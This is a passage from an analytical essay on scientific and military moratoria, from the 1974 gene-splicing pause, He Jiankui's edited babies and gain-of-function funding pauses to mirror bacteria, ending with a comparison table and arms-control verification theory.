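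The laboratory's leaders announced the cloned gene at a press conference in May without mentioning the first attempt. The public learned of it on 30 September, when the reporter Nicholas Wade described it in Science. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists were questioning how the group had worked so much faster than a Harvard team doing similar experiments. The plasmid turned out to be safer than the permitted ones. But Congress was considering laws to regulate the research that spring, and Cook-Deegan thinks news of the breach might have led to stricter controls.

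The second case was a false alarm. An environmental group learned through a freedom of information request that the NIH had no formal agreement on file for Charles Thomas's experiments at Harvard. Thomas was an obvious suspect because he had openly called the dangers imaginary, but investigators found that his laboratory had followed the safety rules.

The third was deliberate. In July 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. His university's review board had not approved the treatment, and rejected the proposal the day after he finished. He had told the patients and the Israeli hospital that he would not use recombinant DNA. Rumours spread among blood specialists, and the Los Angeles Times broke the story in October. Cline lost several grants and resigned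 as head of his department.

These cases came to light through gossip, journalists and campaigners, not inspectors. The San Francisco researchers kept a breach from the public for half a year even though there were written rules and an official committee. The seven-month pause had neither, so the absence of known violations is weaker evidence of compliance than it sounds. But in the half century since, many of the participants have given interviews or written memoirs, and nobody seems to have disclosed a violation. Compliance was probably very high, though nobody can know whether it was universal.

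### Why the pause could hold

Few laboratories could splice genes in 1974, and the people who ran them knew one another. Most were in the United States, where the NIH paid for much of their research, and the agency also funded leading laboratories in Europe. Scientists who openly defied the pause would have risked their grants and reputations. Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the method others wanted to use, had both signed the letter. Many biologists also believed the danger might be real, and they and their staff would have been the first to fall ill.

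The pause was short, and the planned conference gave it a clear end. Cook-Deegan compares it to a few laps of a motor race under a caution flag, when every driver holds position. A few months' lead was also not worth much in 1974, when commercial gene splicing hardly existed. For these reasons, the case is weak evidence about longer pauses. By 1977 laboratories were racing to clone the insulin gene, and researchers in San Francisco used the uncertified plasmid because it worked better than the permitted ones.

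The narrow scope that made agreement easier also drew criticism. On the third morning at Asilomar, the participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of critical scientists. Its signatories did not believe molecular biologists could regulate the field wisely on their own, and wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed their proposal. The public became involved anyway in 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, persuaded Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to suspend some experiments while a citizens' board studied them. The council allowed the work to resume early the next year under rules only slightly stricter than the federal ones, according to Time.

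Berg answers the complaint that Asilomar ignored weapons and the ethics of altering people by saying that these possibilities "were still far in the future". That was reasonable for gene therapy but wrong for weapons, because the Soviet government was already secretly recruiting scientists to make them, although the organisers could not have known this. Yuri Ovchinnikov, who had persuaded the Soviet leadership that the new biology had military uses, ran the Shemyakin Institute in Moscow, where two of the five Soviet delegates to Asilomar worked. There is no evidence that either knew of the weapons programme. A spokesman for the delegation told the conference that scientists could remain united even in a politically divided world.

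### Foreign competition in gene splicing

Fredrickson's account of Asilomar describes scientists who feared lawyers, legislators and restrictions on their own specialities, but it hardly mentions foreign competitors. The race argument appeared later, after the Americans had written detailed rules. A newspaper commentary under the byline of Clifford Grobstein, a biologist, asked whether the United States should prohibit "what the Soviet Union or any other nation may encourage". The author still welcomed the guidelines as a way to gain time. Singer (1977), in *Testimony/California State Legislature*, said that every country able to do the experiments had begun work on safety after Asilomar, so the United States was not alone in restraining itself.

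Some work did move abroad. In 1978 Walter Gilbert of Harvard took a team to England to try to make human insulin in bacteria. The Harvard Crimson's *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked* (1978) explained that the experiment was possible only in Britain, where the rules were less strict. But in the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, Gilbert says he went to Porton Down, the British germ warfare establishment, because it had a maximum-containment laboratory, where researchers changed all their clothes and showered on the way in and out. This suggests that he was not looking for lax conditions. The team worked there for a month but failed to make human insulin.

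The guidelines did more to shift work from one method to another. Genentech, a new Californian company, built its insulin genes chemically instead of cloning natural ones, and *The New Insulin*, in Invention & Technology, notes that Harvard's approach faced heavier restrictions. Genentech made human insulin in August 1978. The rules may have helped decide which American team won, but they did not give the technology to a foreign rival. Cline's trip to Israel and Italy is a clearer case of work moving abroad to avoid rules, though the rules he evaded mainly protected patients.

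### The norm against edited babies

Changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm affects the child and may affect all the child's descendants. Scientists and governments objected to this long before anyone could do it well. By the 1990s Germany had made it a crime, and the NIH committee that reviewed gene therapy said it would not "at present" consider such proposals. The question became urgent after 2012, when researchers developed CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. Early in 2015 several scientists called for a moratorium on making edited babies, and that spring a Chinese team reported the first edited human embryos, which could not have become babies.

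The American, British and Chinese academies of science held a summit on gene editing in Washington that December. Its organisers supported laboratory research on embryos. But they said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate.

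These conditions were much vaguer than Berg's list. The organisers did not say who would decide when society had reached a consensus, and they set no date for a decision. In 2017 a committee of the American academies concluded that trials might one day be acceptable for serious diseases, under strict conditions. He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, cited the committee's report to support his plans, although they did not meet its conditions.

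### He Jiankui

In November 2018 He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited with CRISPR. He had tried to disable the gene for CCR5, a protein HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent a father from infecting his children by washing the sperm, so the edit exposed the twins to an unknown risk for little benefit. MIT Technology Review found the trial in a Chinese medical registry and reported it just before a second international summit opened in Hong Kong, but the girls had already been born. A third child from an edited embryo was born the following year.

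Chinese investigators found that He Jiankui had organised the project privately and used forged ethics papers. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, so he had other men take the blood tests in place of the fathers. But Vermeer notes that other researchers knew of the work and did not stop it. Pollack's telephone call had been enough to make Berg reconsider in 1971, but Berg wanted his colleagues' approval before he acted. He Jiankui was willing to anger his own colleagues, apparently because he expected their anger to turn into admiration.

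In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison for illegal medical practice and fined him three million yuan, then about $430,000. The ministry rules he had broken carried no serious penalty. China introduced one in March 2021, when implanting an edited embryo became an offence under its criminal code, with up to seven years in prison for the most serious cases. In 2024 the government issued ethical guidelines that rule out clinical research of this kind.

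### The call for a moratorium and its opponents

In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in the journal Nature for a global moratorium. They included Berg, who was then 92, and two of the developers of CRISPR, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang. They wanted governments to promise not to permit edited babies for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Each country could then decide for itself, after giving notice and consulting the public. Laboratory research would continue.

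Vermeer reports that many leading scientists agreed embryo editing raised serious problems but thought a moratorium unnecessary and unhelpful. Many countries already prohibited the practice, and He Jiankui had broken existing rules, so another declaration might well not have stopped him. Some opponents of a moratorium also feared that governments would find it hard to lift. The organisers of the Hong Kong summit had condemned He Jiankui's experiment but also said it was time to define a path towards responsible trials. In 2020 an international commission of scientific academies set out criteria for such trials, and in 2021 the World Health Organization recommended ways to govern the field. Vermeer notes that neither body strictly recommended a moratorium.

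The supporters replied, reasonably, that a clear public promise by governments would have made it harder for a scientist to claim that his work was permitted. But the dispute was also about values. Berg had argued in 2004 that the Asilomar model would work less well on questions such as whether to alter inherited genes, because people's ethical and religious views were so hard to reconcile that consensus was unlikely.

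The norm has not collapsed since 2018. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to implant edited embryos, but the Russian health ministry called the idea premature, and he has not announced a pregnancy. No other scientist has announced an edited baby either. Vermeer calls the He affair a failure of governance. Governance did fail the three children, because a breach discovered after a birth can no longer be prevented. But as a general ban, the norm has had one known violator in more than a decade.

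### Start-ups and a ten-year moratorium, 2025–2026

In May 2025 three organisations representing companies and researchers in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on creating gene-edited babies. Their members mostly treat existing patients, whose children do not inherit the edits, so the members would lose little by waiting, and another scandal might damage their field.

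The pressure now comes largely from private companies in the United States. In 2025 Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. Cathy Tie's New York company, Origin Genomics, is testing ways to repair disease-causing genes and hopes to show that the benefits of editing embryos outweigh the risks (Stein, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, 2026). In June 2026 researchers reported editing human embryos at the single-cell stage, and other scientists worried that this could "open the floodgates" (Tangermann, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, 2026). None of this work breaks the norm, which has always allowed laboratory research, but success would remove the safety objection and leave only the ethical ones.

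American law stops these companies from starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo in the United States. Since late 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to do so. The law does not stop private laboratory work, and a separate ban on federal funding for research that destroys embryos leaves the government with little influence over that work. Cook-Deegan describes an earlier case in which the government stopped funding research on in vitro fertilisation and the work continued in private clinics, where officials could not control or even monitor it. Funders later ran into a similar limit when they paused some research on dangerous viruses.

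Companies may also go abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive had looked at places that allow embryo editing, such as the United Arab Emirates. A related technique has already been used abroad. It replaces the mother's faulty mitochondria, which are small structures in the cell with a few genes of their own. In 2016 a New York fertility doctor, John Zhang, announced the first birth from a version of this technique. He had carried out the transfer in Mexico, outside the jurisdiction of American regulators.

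He Jiankui's motives were partly competitive. In an ethics statement quoted by MIT Technology Review, his team described an increasingly competitive global pursuit of gene editing in which "we hope to stand out". But the winner stood to gain mostly fame, and no country's security depended on who produced the first edited child. After He took the lead, the Chinese government imprisoned him and tightened the law, the opposite of what a simple version of the race argument would predict. By 2026, some of the most prominent companies pursuing the technology were American.

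## Pauses on research into more dangerous viruses and mirror bacteria

Research can continue after a government stops paying for it, as American officials found with in vitro fertilisation, and this is also true of experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Flu researchers paused some of their work in 2012, and the US government withheld money from a wider range of projects in 2014 and again in 2025. Scientists are also trying to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror-image molecules. Nobody has made them yet.

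### Why biologists make viruses more dangerous

Gain-of-function research alters an infectious agent or toxin to increase its ability to cause disease, its transmissibility or the range of hosts it can infect, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Scientists do this work to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines. Read broadly, the definition includes a lot of ordinary microbiology, so much of the argument has been about which experiments a pause should cover.

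The argument began with the bird flu virus H5N1. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* recounts that in the early 2000s the virus killed more than 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, but rarely passed from one person to another. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, wanted to know which genetic changes would let it spread among mammals, so that health agencies could watch for those changes in nature. Both teams made viruses that could spread between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people.

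Critics feared that such a virus might escape and start a pandemic, or that the published details would help someone make a weapon. They thought that better surveillance did not justify even a small chance of an escape. Supporters replied that the same virus might evolve naturally anyway, and that it was better to be warned.

### The flu researchers' pause, 2012–2013

On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day pause on some H5N1 research. Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, found only one American precedent in biomedical research, the moratorium on gene splicing. The terms were about as precise as Paul Berg's had been for gene splicing. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the signatories would not do H5N1 research that led to viruses "more transmissible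 in mammals", or experiments with live viruses already known to spread between ferrets.

The researchers' letter did not mention postponing the two papers, as CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* noted. An American advisory board had asked the journals to leave out key details. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* finds no precedent for that request in publicly funded science. The board withdrew its objection to revised versions in March, and both papers were in print by the end of June. The pause therefore delayed the next experiments, but the results that had caused the alarm became available to every flu laboratory in the world.

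The 60-day pause lasted a year. In the autumn of 2012 Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued that work should resume wherever governments had approved it. *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, the letter by Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues that ended the pause, came out in January 2013 with 40 signatories, the original 39 and one more. In WGBH's *Scientists put an end to moratorium on bird flu research* (2013), Fouchier took their agreement as a sign that the benefits outweighed the risks. But the signatories were flu researchers, many with a professional interest in the answer, so their agreement does not settle the question.

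Nobody seems to have broken the pause, although there were no laboratory inspections to confirm this. The signatories came from many of the leading flu laboratories, and Hualan Chen, a prominent bird flu researcher in China, signed the final letter, so there was no obvious rival outside the agreement.

The international pause turned into a set of national ones that ended at different times. The letter said the pause's aims had been "met in some countries" and were close to being met in others. It asked scientists to keep waiting where governments had not yet set conditions, which then included the United States and American-funded laboratories abroad. A European-funded laboratory could therefore start before an American one, though the head start was short.

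### The American funding pause, 2014–2017

In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories had a run of accidents. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and forgotten vials of smallpox turned up in a storeroom on the NIH campus. Neither accident involved gain-of-function research, but careful institutions that could lose track of smallpox could also lose track of an enhanced flu virus. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) gave these incidents as the reason for a review.

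On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. The U.S. Government (2014) described this as a pause to deliberate about risks and benefits, not as a ban. According to HHS, the federal health department, work under government contracts had to stop, but scientists already working under grants were only asked to pause.

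Reardon (2014) reported that the short list of viruses left out Ebola, although the virologist Ian Lipkin wanted guidelines in place before anyone proposed making a more dangerous strain.

When the pause ended, press reports said it had affected 21 projects. By then the NIH had exempted ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS. Some MERS researchers had complained that the pause was blocking the animal studies they needed to test drugs and vaccines. The exemption of nearly half the projects suggests that either the pause was too broad at first or the NIH granted exemptions too easily, but it is hard to tell which without the details of each project.

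The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, after three years and two months, as Feedstuffs' *NIH lifts funding pause on gain-of-function research* reported. The health department replaced it with a committee to review the risks and benefits of work likely to create an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic before the department funded it. The review covered any such pathogen, while the pause had covered only three kinds of virus. But the committee worked largely in private. In February 2019 the journal Science revealed that it had approved new projects by Kawaoka and Fouchier, whose experiments had started the controversy, without a public announcement.

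### Work outside the pause

From 2014 to 2017, a foreign laboratory funded by its own government, or an American one funded by a private donor, could legally run experiments that an NIH contractor could not. No international register of such experiments existed, so the number of laboratories that ran them is unknown. There seems to be no well-documented case of a scientist taking a halted project abroad during those years, but this is weak evidence that such moves were rare, because a scientist who made one would have had little reason to publicize it.

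A clearer example of the gap came in the United States in 2022, after the pause, when researchers at Boston University made a hybrid of two strains of the COVID-19 virus. The NIH said the university should have consulted it first. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself and had used federal money only to develop tools and techniques, so it had no duty to report them. Local authorities had approved the work. Nobody had moved the research to escape the rules, but the case shows how easily a different funding source can put an experiment outside them.

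The best-known dispute is about the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, though some of the facts are well established. In 2014, a few months before the funding pause, the NIH awarded a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, which passed part of it to the Wuhan institute for research on bat coronaviruses. In 2016 NIH staff asked whether some planned experiments fell under the pause. They let the work go ahead on condition that EcoHealth would stop and report if a modified virus grew much better than the original. In October 2021 the NIH told Congress that mice given one modified virus had become sicker than mice given the original, and that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly. EcoHealth disputed that it had failed to report promptly. In January 2025 the health department barred it from federal funding for five years.

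Whether these experiments broke the pause is still disputed. The NIH says they did not meet its criteria. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* argues from released emails that the reviewers relied on assumptions and avoided deeper checks. The group campaigns against this kind of research, but the emails are evidence that the review was informal. The answer depends largely on how the restricted research is defined. Lawrence Tabak, the NIH's principal deputy director, told a House subcommittee in 2024 that the agency had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan in the generic sense of the term, but not the kind its rules covered. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* had described the pause as applying to projects intended to enhance a virus. On that reading, a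 scientist could produce a more dangerous virus without breaking the pause, as long as that wasn't the aim.

A separate allegation is that the pandemic began with a laboratory accident in Wuhan. Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* calls the idea unsupported in its title, but the CIA said in January 2025, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely than a natural one. Even if the CIA is right, the American-funded experiments are not necessarily to blame. The viruses used in them were only distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a repost of a Science article.

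Wuhan is poor evidence that pauses push research abroad, though people often cite it as proof. The grant predated the pause, and the Wuhan institute had Chinese funding and its own research programme. An American agency reviewed the proposal during its own pause and decided that the pause did not apply. The case does show how little a funder can check from a distance. American officials later asked for the institute's laboratory records and never received them.

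### The executive order of 2025

The Biden administration issued broader rules in May 2024, partly in response to the Wuhan dispute. They were due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them.

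The order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous" gain-of-function research in China and other countries of concern. In the United States, it suspended such research until a new policy was ready, which officials had 120 days to write. It also gave them 180 days to produce a strategy for research done without federal money, including proposals for new laws where existing powers fell short.

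The suspension came quickly. In June, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) told researchers that the agency was terminating or suspending projects under the order. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted more than 40 suspended awards in the summer of 2025, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis. An NIH official had flagged another 172 for possible suspension. Tuberculosis was an odd target because it spreads slowly and is treatable with antibiotics, so scientists don't usually expect it to cause an explosive epidemic. Other suspended projects studied antibodies and used no live pathogens.

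The policy took much longer and missed its deadline in early September 2025. Reason (2025) reported signs that the NIH was still paying for risky work on viruses. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had briefly advised the agency on the new rules and wanted strict ones, called the delay "very disappointing". The government had halted dozens of projects, many of which may not have been dangerous, while critics of gain-of-function research complained that it was still funding some of the experiments that worried them most.

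The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. It bans federal funding for research likely to produce any of seven results with serious consequences for society, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or recreating an extinct one. If researchers are unsure whether the ban covers a project, an independent committee must review it before an agency can fund it. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from new federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

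Even some who favour strict controls found the wording too vague. In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch says the possible readings "range from too permissive to too restrictive". In a Science report that Huxiu published in Chinese (2026), Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out that researchers cannot always predict an experiment's result, which is why they run it.

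The suspension was still in force in late 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that flagged projects would stay paused until the agency had issued detailed guidance and the review committee existed. The committee was due in October and the guidance by 17 November, although another passage of the policy allows agencies until January 2027. Harvard Medical School was still advising researchers to watch for the guidance in a list of policy changes with entries up to 16 November. The suspension had been imposed pending a policy due in four months, but by then it had lasted about a year and a half.

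The policy only partly closes the funding gap. A university that takes any federal money for the life sciences must now report dangerous gain-of-function research that someone else pays for. A company that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar controls. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all American organisations would require a new law. The order called for proposals more than a year before the policy came out, but the policy includes only a plan for a working group to explore the options.

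These pauses happened without anyone having to win an argument about a race with rivals. The US government stopped alone, and the order treated Chinese laboratories mainly as a source of accidents, not as competitors that might get ahead. The main scientific objection, from the American Society for Microbiology, was that the country would be less prepared for outbreaks. The fear of rivals was weak because a country gains little from being first to make a more contagious flu virus, unless it wants a weapon, and an escape anywhere could reach everyone. That undermines premise 3, that it is worse for a rival to get there first than for us to. For the same reason, a unilateral pause protects a country only partly if the work continues elsewhere.

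### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, while DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of this reversed. Nobody can yet make a mirror cell, but chemists can already make some mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

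In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in Science that nobody should build mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might evade many of the defences of people, animals and plants. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. The scientists thought a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away. They asked funders not to support attempts to build one, but did not object to most work on mirror molecules. Spektrum's *Spiegelbakterien bergen beispiellose Risiken* ("Mirror bacteria pose unprecedented risks") reported the warning in Germany, and CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* described scientists in many countries taking up the question.

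The idea of a moratorium spread quickly. In 2025 a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some of the scientists who expect the technology to arrive want to ban such research or at least restrict it heavily. The American policy of July 2026 counts the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research and so denies it federal money. But as of September 2026 no government had passed a law against it, and some scientists thought a ban premature, as *Science* reported.

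Few of the critics want to build mirror bacteria. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes John Glass, a synthetic biologist who signed the warning, as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" it is a very bad idea. The harder disagreement is over where research should stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, would let chemists produce mirror drugs far more easily, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. If a moratorium allows this work, anyone who later ignores the ban on the final step will have less left to do. Forbidding it, however, would give up real medical benefits to avoid a danger that nobody has been able to test. That danger depends partly on whether a mirror bacterium could find enough to eat.

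Something that doesn't exist yet is probably easier to stop. No company sells mirror bacteria, and few careers depend on them. Kate Adamala, one of the scientists behind the warning, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. Fouchier and Kawaoka, by contrast, had finished their experiments and were waiting to publish when their pause began. Fear of rivals is also a weak argument against pausing here, because a bacterium that might infect its makers along with everyone else would give them little advantage.

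But so far the restraint has required little sacrifice, because nobody can yet make a mirror bacterium. The norm will be tested when a single laboratory can afford the remaining steps, and one person like He Jiankui would then be enough to break it. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, November 2026) reported that scientists may now have a way to detect mirror life. That could help inspectors who are allowed into a laboratory, but finding a mirror bacterium in the wild would mean that the moratorium had already failed.

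## What separated the moratoria that held from those that failed

The table lists the main cases so far, including two weapons that the United States built without any moratorium. The last column shows whether people argued that a rival would carry on, and whether they were right.

| Case | Promise | Means of checking | Outcome | How long it held | Race argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1939–1945 | None | Spies, later captured laboratories | United States built it | – | Made. Reasonable at first, wrong from 1942 |
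| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–1952 | None, though advisers proposed one | New instruments for detecting tests | United States built it | – | Made. Right that the Soviet Union would build one |
| Nuclear test halt, 1958–1961 | Separate declarations by three states | Distant instruments, poor for small underground tests | Soviet Union resumed openly | Almost 3 years | Made. Right, but the Soviet gain was not decisive |
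| Partial test ban, 1963 | Treaty against tests in the air, in space and under water | Instruments outside the testing country | No such tests by the original parties | 63 years so far | Made. The feared Soviet resumption never came |
| Soviet test halt, 1985–1987 | Unilateral declaration, renewed several times | Seismometers, some of them American | Soviet Union kept it, then ended it openly | 19 months | Minor. The United States was the one that carried on |
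| Test moratoria since the early 1990s | National declarations and a treaty not yet in force | Worldwide monitoring network | No open test by the five main powers since 1996, but accusations of very small ones | 30 years so far | Made. Unresolved |
| Germ weapons, from 1969 | American renunciation, then a treaty | Intelligence only | United States complied almost fully, Soviet Union cheated for about 20 years | Never, in the Soviet Union | Made. Soviet officials were wrong about the United States |
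| Gene splicing, 1974–1975 | Scientists' request to defer two types of experiment | None | No known breach | 7 months | Hardly made until later |
| Edited babies, since 2015 | Scientists' statement | None | One known violator | 3 years until the first breach | Hardly made |
| Bird flu research, 2012–2013 | Voluntary pause by 39 researchers | None | No known breach | 1 year | Hardly made |
| American funding of risky virus research, 2014–2017 | Funder's pause | Review of grants | Lifted, with a dispute over work in Wuhan | 3 years 2 months | Hardly made |
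| American funding of risky virus research, since 2025 | Executive order | Review of grants | Still in force in late 2026 | About 1½ years so far | Hardly made |
| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | Scientists' warning | None | Nobody can make one yet | 2 years, untested | Hardly made |

Thirteen cases are too few for statistics, and two of them involve no promise. The cases aren't independent either, since the Soviet resumption of 1961 was one reason American officials refused to join Gorbachev's moratorium in 1985. Small changes in classification can also change the results considerably. If China did set off a nuclear explosion in 2020, one of the longest-lasting moratoria changes from kept to broken.

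The table has few cases, so it is most useful for refuting sweeping claims, such as that great powers never stop while a rival might cheat, or that states always keep the treaties they sign. It is weak evidence about any technology that could decide a war, because no government in the table promised to give one up. Truman could have forgone the hydrogen bomb in 1950, but he chose to pursue it.

Legal form explains little about which moratoria held. The declarations of 1958 lasted three years, and those of the 1990s have lasted about thirty. The 1963 treaty held, but the Soviet Union was preparing to break the germ weapons treaty before it took effect. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reached the same view about legal form after studying many more attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient bans on poison to modern limits on missiles.

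### Military value and horror

Scharre and Lamberth think a restriction succeeds when states want it and can make it work. Whether they want it depends on how useful the weapon is compared with how horrible it seems. Making it work is easier if everyone knows exactly what is forbidden, armies can obey in practice, each side can see whether the others are obeying, and only a few countries need to agree. Military value matters most. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than poison gas, but states have mostly given up gas and kept nuclear weapons because they are so much more effective.

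Simple bans have also done better than complicated ones. The ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently has held so far. Early twentieth-century rules that allowed submarines and bombers but restricted their use collapsed in wartime because they were impractical in combat. Clear wording seems to have helped in the cases above too. The 1963 test ban leaves little doubt about what it forbids, whereas officials still argue about which virus experiments the 2014 funding pause covered.

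The germ weapons treaty is harder to explain this way. It completely banned a weapon that American experts considered slow and unreliable, yet it was the worst failure in the table. Soviet leaders had listened to experts who disagreed with the American view. Rivals can disagree for decades about a weapon's military value, because it is partly a matter of opinion.

The reasoning can also be circular, because it is easy to decide that a weapon had little value once states have given it up. Judgments about how horrific a weapon is are no more reliable. Scharre and Lamberth admit that it is unclear why death by poison should be worse than many other deaths in war, and point out that police may use tear gas on rioters but armies may not use it on enemy soldiers.

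### When inspectors would learn too much

Arms races are expensive, and both sides would usually be better off agreeing to the same balance of power without one, but each fears the other will cheat in secret. A state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom do this because inspectors would also learn things useful in a war, such as where a base is weakest.

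In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches it. In each period, arming costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, the other state still detects the attempt with probability *τ*. A deal that relies only on spies, satellites and other means that need no cooperation is possible when

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

Here *S* is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war, which is also the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. *G* is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapon than if the other state caught and punished it. *δ* is a number slightly below 1 that makes later payoffs count for less. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected gain minus the cost of arming.

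The larger the winner's advantage, *G*, the higher the chance of detection needed to deter cheating. In an invented example, *λ* is 0.1, *S* is 10, *k* is 1 and, for simplicity, *δ* is 1. An 11 per cent chance of detection in each period is then enough if *G* is 30, but the chance has to be about 67 per cent if *G* is 80.

If outsiders can't watch a state closely enough to deter cheating, the state has to admit inspectors. The deal then also requires that what the inspectors learn not make attacking the state, or arming against it, more attractive than keeping the deal. If inspections that thorough would reveal too much, no deal is possible.

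The model implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon and however slow the other side's response. A state that detected cheating at once would be no worse off than without a deal. But this assumes that it could respond as quickly as it would have without the deal. In 1961 the United States learned immediately that the Soviet Union had resumed testing, but was not ready to test in the atmosphere for almost eight months. A country that has let its own programme run down may respond too late even with perfect detection.

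The naval treaties between the world wars fit the theory well. In 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit the size and total tonnage of their battleships and to build almost no new ones for ten years. The 1930 London treaty extended the pause to 1936. The treaties provided no inspectors, and hardly needed them, because spies could watch the dockyards where battleships took years to build. The same governments never agreed to limit aircraft or armies. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, so checking would have required inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks had fallen.

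Spies were worse at measuring ships than at counting them. Downs and colleagues list two American aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons, against a limit of 33,000, and Japanese and Italian cruisers about 20 per cent larger than announced. They also cite the giant battleship Yamato, but Japan began building it in 1937, after the treaty had expired. One historian they quote thinks the United States missed most of Japan's violations. But these violations mattered less than Japan's decision to leave the treaty. Japan gave notice in 1934, as the Washington treaty allowed, so the other navies had two years' warning before the limits lapsed.

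The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can reduce the conflict between verifying compliance and protecting military secrets. The missiles moved on trucks, so satellites could not keep track of them. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them itself. The final treaty allowed more limited inspections, with a sensor at a missile factory that could detect a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders under Gorbachev had meanwhile come to believe that inspections would embarrass their military more than weaken it. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), as summarised by New Books Network, Vaynman argues that the uncertainty created by new leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible.

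Several cases in the table fit the theory too. The 1963 test ban covered only explosions that each side could detect from outside, and in 2001 the United States rejected inspections for germ weapons partly to protect its secrets. Reagan's refusal to stop testing in 1985 does not fit, because better verification would not have changed his mind. The model does not account for a government that wants to test regardless of what its rival does.

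### Whether the promise required a sacrifice

States may comply with treaties because they choose easy ones. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a school board that cuts orchestra rehearsals, finds no increase in mistakes at concerts and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra may have switched to easier pieces.

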